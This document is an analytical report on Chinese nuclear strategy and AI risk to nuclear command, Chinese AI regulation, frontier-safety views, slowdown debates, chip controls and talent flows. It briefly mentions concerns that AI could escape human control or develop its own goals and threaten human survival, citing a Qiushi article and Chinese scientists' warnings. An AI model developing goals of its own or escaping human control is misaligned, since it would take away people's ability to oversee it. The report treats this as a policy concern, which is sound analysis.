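Zhang, a nuclear specialist at Harvard's Belfer Center, makes the best case for the military explanation. Drawing on Chinese-language sources, he argues that China has always built its nuclear force against whichever country its leaders considered the main enemy. In the 1980s this was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building missiles and producing material for warheads once it could retaliate against Soviet cities. It could barely retaliate against the United States, but that hardly mattered while the two countries were almost allies. After 2011, Chinese leaders began to treat the United States as the main threat, and by the same standard a force designed against the Soviet Union was no longer enough.

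This answers part of Zhao's argument. If Chinese leaders did not see the United States as the enemy in 1983, their calm about Reagan's programme is weak evidence of how they would react to missile defences now.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a country that wants only to retaliate might still build a large arsenal. Suppose China has 100 missiles, 20% of them survive an American first strike, and defences stop half of the survivors. China can then launch 20 missiles, and 10 get through. If AI-aided tracking helps the attacker find more launchers and cuts survival to 5%, only five missiles survive, and on average two or three get through. China would need 400 missiles to get 10 through. In general, the number needed is the number that must get through, divided by the share that survives the first strike, then by the share of survivors that gets past the defences.

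| Share surviving the first strike | Missiles needed if defences stop half | Missiles needed if defences stop three-quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100 | 200 |
| 10% | 200 | 400 |
| 5% | 400 | 800 |

The aim in every row is for ten missiles to arrive, so a fourfold buildup does not prove that China has adopted a more aggressive strategy. The table also weakens Zhao's point that American improvements were too gradual to explain a sudden expansion. When few missiles already survive, a further drop of five percentage points in the share that survives can double the number required.

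The calculation assumes that the survival rate stays the same as the force grows, which is unlikely. An attacker who aims two warheads at each of China's 320 silos would need 640, over a third of the warheads the United States deploys, so extra silos protect one another to some extent. In the example, raising the survival rate back from 5% to 20% through better hiding or more mobile launchers would help as much as adding 300 missiles. Zhao thinks the choice of silos, which China can build quickly and satellites can easily count, suggests that Xi wanted to show strength soon. The arithmetic also does not account for why Chinese experts saw no need for a rapid buildup. AI is also unlikely to have started the buildup, since both Zhao and Zhang place the key decisions around 2015 and 2016, but it could well be a reason to continue.

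Both accounts start from Xi's belief that the United States had become a serious opponent. In practice, they differ on what might slow the buildup. Zhang expects its extent to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons (those aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces) Washington builds. Limits on American weapons would help less on Zhao's account, because he sees Beijing's main grievance as political. In theory, China could stop building once it had enough warheads to retaliate, but it is much harder to say how many would earn it the respect Xi wants.

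### The case that China wants to coerce

Others think China is deliberately moving towards using nuclear weapons as leverage. Erickson (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military at the US Naval War College, argues that Xi regards them as central to great-power status, to "constraining American options" and to putting coercive pressure on Taiwan. On this view, the weapons would help China in an attack on Taiwan even if it never fired them, because an American president would think harder about intervening against a country with hundreds of missiles that can reach American cities.

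Some of Zhao's own evidence supports this. Many Chinese experts concluded that Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats had limited NATO's help to Ukraine. Chinese military writings disclosed in the mid-2000s also discuss "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold", which means threatening nuclear use in response to a major conventional attack. The Rocket Force does not seem to think such a threat breaks China's no-first-use pledge, as long as China does not use nuclear weapons first.

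But Zhao doubts that plans for Taiwan explain the scale of the buildup. Intercontinental missiles have no direct role in managing a limited nuclear exchange in the region, and Chinese strategists are increasingly confident that China could win there with conventional forces. He expects bolder nuclear signalling in a crisis, but considers the risk that China would openly break its pledge relatively low. The coercion argument is stronger as a warning about how China could use its new force than as an explanation of why China built it.

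Claims that China is about to catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons need more support. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes US official Christopher Yeaw, who told the UN Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years. If parity means matching the about 1,800 warheads that the United States deploys, China would have to add nearly 240 a year to get there in five years. It has added fewer than 50 a year on average since 2019.

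### How AI could raise the risk

*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies in November 2026. According to the article, Chinese military researchers worry that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Published studies do not show what Xi believes, and researchers who specialize in a threat have some reason to exaggerate it. However, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS, which has co-hosted Carnegie's dialogues, told the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

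A missile on a truck survives by moving. If analysts take hours to find it in satellite images, it will have left before a weapon arrives. Software that finds launchers within minutes removes much of that protection. Submarines are harder to find, but OpenAI has described a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster by 2030. Detection technology would then overtake the US Navy's planned Columbia-class missile submarines before the last of the twelve had gone to sea. OpenAI offers the tenfold figure as a premise for discussion, not a forecast. But China may react before anyone proves that such tracking works, because its planners cannot tell how good the American systems are and Xi tells officials to prepare for the worst case.

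A country can protect vulnerable missiles by firing them before the enemy's warheads land. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, the Pentagon said in December 2025 that China was making progress towards this ability and disclosed that China had test-launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession a year earlier. Missiles that can be launched this way don't need to be hidden, but leaders have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. AI could shorten that time further. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science, whom Stanciuc quotes from Buckley's review, wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. If Chinese commanders believe that, they may feel they have to act just as fast.

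Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early-warning and surveillance systems could also greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gave leaders more time. Everyone benefits if a system can confirm within seconds that a radar has picked up a satellite and not a missile. The effect on risk depends largely on whether governments use the time saved to check warnings or to act sooner.

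There is some reason to worry about false alarms on the Chinese side. In 2018 Saalman, who had by then left the Beijing centre, analysed 904 Chinese technical writings on AI and found that the writers mostly feared false negatives, or missing a real attack. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* contrasts this with the views of American military analysts. It also cites official Chinese praise in 2025 for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed command. Chinese researchers do know about false alarms, but a system tuned to miss no attacks will usually produce more of them.

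Commanders may also trust a machine too readily, which Kimball (2026) calls automation bias in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. He notes that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong, and that a commander under pressure might choose from an algorithm's list of responses without considering the options it left out.

Mixing conventional and nuclear systems makes such mistakes more dangerous. Zhao, Li Bin and James Acton, a Carnegie colleague in Washington, wrote about this problem in *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement* (2018). Zhao also contributed to Carnegie's later study of hacking and nuclear command. Some Chinese missiles can carry either kind of warhead. Targeting software may correctly identify the launcher but not the warhead, so an American strike on what looked like a conventional missile could destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent.

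Zhao has published little on AI itself. Carnegie's biography lists missile defence and hypersonic weapons among his subjects, but not AI. In July 2026 he joined a panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems at an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy. The assembly called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, according to APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts to which Zhao belongs. Neither APLN nor Kimball, who sat on the same panel, reports what Zhao said there.

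### What Biden and Xi agreed

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful coming from two rivals, but its scope is narrow. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, points out that it applies only to the decision itself, not to AI elsewhere in nuclear command and control. A president could comply fully and still have only 90 seconds to act on a false picture assembled by AI.

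AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to machines, and that the real dangers include arms racing and miscalculation. If so, the Lima statement rules out something neither government wanted to do. Kimball proposes going further, with regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations and automatic "firebreaks" to block AI actions that lead towards escalation. Checking the reports would be harder than agreeing to them, since neither military will want to show the other its software.

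### Zhao's 2026 proposals and the objections to them

*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) examines how China and the United States misread each other. Each sees its own policy as a response to the other's. Chinese analysts call a nuclear strategy aggressive if it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats or aims to win a nuclear war. They think American strategy does both, because the United States keeps the option of first use and wants to be able to limit the damage from a retaliatory strike. American officials reply that they would use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances and that limiting damage is sensible. They expect China to threaten escalation if it is losing a conventional war.

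Zhao's 2024 report shows how this can turn into an arms race. China may want smaller, more accurate nuclear options to answer a limited American strike without starting an all-out war. Washington is likely to see those weapons as preparation for Chinese first use and improve its ability to destroy China's remaining forces. Beijing would then fear a disarming strike and build more weapons. The two sides' different definitions of "strategic stability" make the problem harder to discuss. Chinese leaders mean a good overall relationship in which Washington respects China's political system and core interests, whereas American officials usually mean the narrower nuclear condition.

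The new paper covers six areas of dispute, including missile defence, outer space and the possible spread of nuclear weapons in the region. Zhao sees little prospect of an arms control treaty soon. He recommends smaller steps on transparency, signalling and restraint, and asks both governments to examine how their own policies disadvantage them. In 2024 he had suggested that Beijing work out what kind of reassurance it wants and assure its neighbours that it will not attack them with conventional forces. He also suggested that Washington distinguish likely threats from remote ones and make its nuclear policy less ambiguous.

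Many American strategists would dispute that restraint makes their country safer. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues that the United States should stop accepting mutual vulnerability, because any two of the three big nuclear powers could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. The Trump administration is already moving away from mutual vulnerability with Golden Dome, its plan to expand American air and missile defences. American restraint could also worry allies. APLN's *It’s Time to Talk About No First Use* notes Japan's fear that an unconditional American no-first-use pledge might embolden China's conventional forces.

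Reassurance may also fail. Tiedens (2026), in *Risks of Racing*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that Russian and Chinese perceptions of threat are "relatively inelastic" because they depend on domestic politics and old distrust. This finding counts against Zhao's proposals, but also against the hope that an American buildup will push Beijing into concessions.

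If Xi is building weapons for political reasons, and Beijing will not discuss nuclear risks until Washington settles the political ones, as Zhao's earlier findings suggest, then small technical steps may not interest Xi. The Chinese experts most likely to favour such steps are those Zhao says Xi's system has sidelined. Zhao's best answer to these problems is in the 2024 report, where he found no evidence in leaders' statements that China seeks parity. He thinks Xi is probably deciding the arsenal's size step by step, which would leave room for talks to influence the next decision.

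## Research on Chinese AI policy and technology competition

Matt Sheehan of the Endowment's Asia Program and Scott Singer of its technology programme direct most of Carnegie's research on Chinese AI from Washington. The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* describes their project as drawing on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. Their colleagues study robotics, biosecurity and industrial policy. Carnegie China adds work on talent, energy and Southeast Asia, including the 2026 article *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. The two groups also have an older connection through MacroPolo, Damien Ma's former think tank, for which Sheehan wrote about China's national AI plan in 2018.

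### How a Chinese AI rule gets made

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found little sign that Xi Jinping decided China's AI rules, although many foreigners assume he decides every important Chinese policy. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields but did not do so for AI, and the texts lacked the uncompromising approach typical of his interventions. To find out who shaped the rules, Sheehan traces each term and requirement in a finished rule back to where it first appeared.

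He sorts the results into four layers, which he calls a policy funnel. A new product or a public scandal creates a problem. Xi's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about remedies, and ministries and party bodies turn some of those proposals into rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces China's rule on "deep synthesis", its term for media that AI generates or alters, to February 2019. That month, an internet user known as Face Change Bro swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and within two days he had apologised and taken it down. Two months later, a subcommittee of the legislature proposed a ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness.

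Meanwhile the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, asked an industry alliance to study deepfakes. The alliance's committee collected examples of deepfake software and worked on ways to detect fakes. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store and set off another public argument. That November the CAC rushed out a rule that banned "fake news" made with deep learning and required labels on false video and audio, but the rule was too vague about which products it covered.

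Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and film and games businesses, had reason to fear a harsher rule. In a May 2020 report, its research institute called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The party's Central Committee still used "deepfakes" when it added the subject to its list of legal issues that December. But the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term, with a much wider definition that included text and image editing. Tencent may have gained a more favorable name for its business while unintentionally bringing more of that business under the rule.

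Most of the drafting of China's deep synthesis regulation took place out of public view. A bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes the text of a rule and circulates it to other bureaus and then to ministries. The public can then comment, and the ministries see the text again. The CAC may consult more than a hundred outside experts on one rule. It signed the final version of the deep synthesis regulation with two ministries on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

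Sheehan admits that it is a mystery how Tencent's term got into the draft. He has much better evidence for the origin of a clause in the earlier rule on recommendation algorithms, which protects workers whose schedules are set by software. Advisers who helped with the drafting told him that the clause came from the outcry over a 2020 magazine article about delivery riders running red lights to meet an app's deadlines.

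The method starts from rules that China adopted, so it provides little information about proposals that officials rejected early, and it could make the system look more open to outside ideas than it is. Police often detained the leaders of delivery riders' strikes while regulators were writing protections for the riders.

### What the rules require

China had three main AI rules by the summer of 2023.

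| Rule | Main requirements |
| --- | --- |
| Recommendation algorithms (in force March 2022) | Platforms must promote content that fits official values and step in by hand on lists of hot topics. Users can switch recommendations off, delete the tags used to profile them and ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights. Companies must avoid unreasonable price discrimination and protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithm. |
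| Synthetic media (in force January 2023) | Providers must check prompts and outputs, block fake news and have users register under their real names. They must put a digital watermark in all generated content and a visible label on anything that could mislead the public. |
| Generative AI (published July 2023) | Providers must meet their existing duties under the two earlier rules. In practice, regulators hold up registration until they are satisfied with a model. |

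All three regulations rely on an algorithm registry, a government database for systems that could sway public opinion. Companies list the data they trained on and assess their own security, and the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a small part of each filing. The registry began as a record but came to work more like a licence. A draft standard from October 2023 would require less than 4% objectionable material in each training dataset and acceptable answers to more than 90% of sensitive prompts. One possible reason for tolerating some unacceptable answers is that each reaches a single user, rather than the millions who see a viral post.

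The CAC's April 2023 draft rule on generative AI would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no company training on millions of websites could do. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu, a search company with its own chatbot, lobbied quietly. The final text three months later was considerably softer.

Singer and Sheehan explain the softening in a history of Chinese AI policy (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They argue that the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. By 2023 ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, and youth unemployment had reached 21.3%. The theory is plausible, but it rests on only two completed changes of direction, in 2020 and 2022, and is hard to separate from the simpler explanation that the draft was unworkable and experts said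 so.

China has since added more rules. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that by July 2026 China also had strict rules for companion chatbots and early safeguards for AI agents. The State Council put a national AI law on its agenda in 2023, but by 2025 China had delayed it in favour of piecemeal rules like these. The new rules fit Singer and Sheehan's prediction that a more confident China would tighten control, though a less confident government might also have regulated new products such as companion chatbots and agents.

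Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's registration and testing systems without copying its censorship. He also says the rules give Chinese citizens real protection from companies but none from the state.

### Whether Chinese leaders worry about frontier AI

Until about 2023 it was hard to tell whether Chinese officials shared Western fears about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This was partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises *anquan* may be talking about censorship, hacking or a system that escapes human control.

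Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, begins with Chinese scientists' warnings about advanced AI. In 2021 Gao Wen, who runs a major state-backed laboratory, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people, warning that without enough countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In October 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of human extinction. Such statements carry more weight in China than they might elsewhere, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders have less say in public debates than they do in America.

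The most important party document is the decision of the Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. It called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan noted that the phrase appeared in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and that a separate section dealt with online content, so the party probably had large-scale accidents in mind. But the commentaries that followed were mixed. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology".

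In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to work out what CnAISDA is. The association's leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua, Carnegie's former host. Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

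However, the association mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Singer and colleagues think the government supports it largely because China wants a place in international discussions. In 2024 Sheehan found that Chinese companies published relatively little safety research. He also heard scholars and policy advisers repeat an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

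Gao told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI over "one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He may not have changed his mind since 2021. By 2024 he was already describing human-level AI as a distant possibility, and someone who believes that can take the danger seriously and still see no reason to slow down now.

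Carnegie's evidence shows that expert opinion and what the party is willing to say have changed much more than what companies have to do. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column. Officials may worry about unemployment sooner than about catastrophe. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that fear of AI displacing workers has risen sharply over two years and, as far as he can tell, has reached senior party officials.

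### Chinese reactions to a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. In it he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quoted experts who thought Americans on both sides of the argument wanted to contain China.

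For *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) read state editorials and China's technology and business press, and talked to people in its AI policy community. They concluded that most of those people were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. A few influential people said privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response.

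The timing supports this reading. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government responded only when Amodei combined the idea with an attack on the Communist Party and a request for tighter chip controls. His essay was also more prominent than the earlier statements, which may partly explain the difference.

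The private conversations are harder to assess, because Chinese experts who talk to an American think tank are probably more internationally minded than their colleagues, and they know what their visitors hope to hear. Gao's speech two weeks after the study came out was closer to rejection than to scepticism. But on 16 November the party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* had warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

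In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer says that Beijing may change its position once Chinese developers see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This prediction can be tested, but only after such evidence appears.

For the meantime, Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make AI safer for its own reasons, and they would exchange information about threats and testing without signing a binding agreement. He accepts that a test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. As a rule of thumb, he would share a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with a rival. Brookings has taken up the idea. But Sheehan would refuse if Chinese officials offered safety measures in return for more chips, because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will carry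 it out half-heartedly.

### DeepSeek and the chip controls

The debate over chips intensified in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known company connected to a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model. Singer and Sheehan judged the model comparable to the most advanced American ones. Xi met the company's founder, and local governments and state-owned firms rushed to adopt DeepSeek's software. The authorities also began screening potential investors, and some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Despite this enthusiasm, venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

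Singer and Sheehan's account suggests that R1 is weak evidence about what strict export controls would do, though many people took it as proof that American controls had failed. The controls, which limit the sale of certain technology abroad, have covered the advanced chips used to train large models since October 2022. They had only a modest effect at first because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chip designer Nvidia made new ones that complied with the rules. By mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan thought the chip shortage might be hurting, and noted that DeepSeek's next model could be late for lack of chips.

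The main argument that export controls slow China down is that they leave Chinese researchers with far less computing power, a view Sheehan still held in July 2026. In another Carnegie article, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Noah Tan argues that if Washington keeps restricting China's access to frontier AI, it will eventually have to limit cloud access as well, because companies that cannot buy chips can rent them abroad.

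People who argue that the controls encourage Chinese self-reliance also draw on Carnegie's work. Singer and colleagues describe Xi pressing for self-sufficiency at every level of AI, and Sheehan calls Chinese researchers "incredibly inventive" with the computing power they have. He expects that some future advances in safety testing may come from China. But neither he nor Singer says the controls have backfired. Xi's drive for self-reliance also predates the 2022 controls. It was part of his economic strategy by 2020, and Alibaba and Baidu had already designed their own AI chips by then. Earlier American pressure may have contributed, since Washington restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, but China would very likely be trying to make its own chips today anyway. The controls probably made the effort more urgent.

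By late 2026 China was much closer to the United States in AI models than in computing power. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, described an April Stanford report that found China had nearly closed the performance gap. The best Chinese models are now some months behind the leading American ones. But Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, found that China was still significantly behind in computing power and data centre construction.

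Both sides can cite this result. China has stayed within months of the leader with far fewer chips, so the controls have not kept it out of the frontier. With more chips it might have caught up entirely, but nobody can test that. Having fewer chips may also hurt a follower less than a leader. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, says that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work. Amodei wants to stop them from "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. If Chinese companies depend heavily on such methods, chip controls could keep China behind without letting the gap grow very large.

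A chip shortage may also do damage that model rankings don't show. A company trains a model once but needs chips every time someone uses it. AI+, China's main AI policy and the one Xi cares most about, aims to spread the technology through factories, hospitals and laboratories. Singer and Sheehan warned in 2025 that a lack of hardware could hold this back. Zilan Qian, a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to develop through robots that learn from the physical world. She thinks the chip shortage and China's strength in manufacturing help explain why.

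### Where the researchers go

AI researchers, like chips, are a scarce resource. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes an enduring American strength in AI that was "built on Chinese talent". But China is training a growing share of the field. Half of the researchers who presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Stanford report found that few AI experts were still moving to the United States.

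These findings are compatible because Chinese researchers who moved to the United States years ago can stay there while fewer young ones follow. The United States would then keep its advantage for some time and lose it gradually as the older group retired or went home. Export controls do not affect this trend, but American visa policy and China's reported orders to its leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States could.
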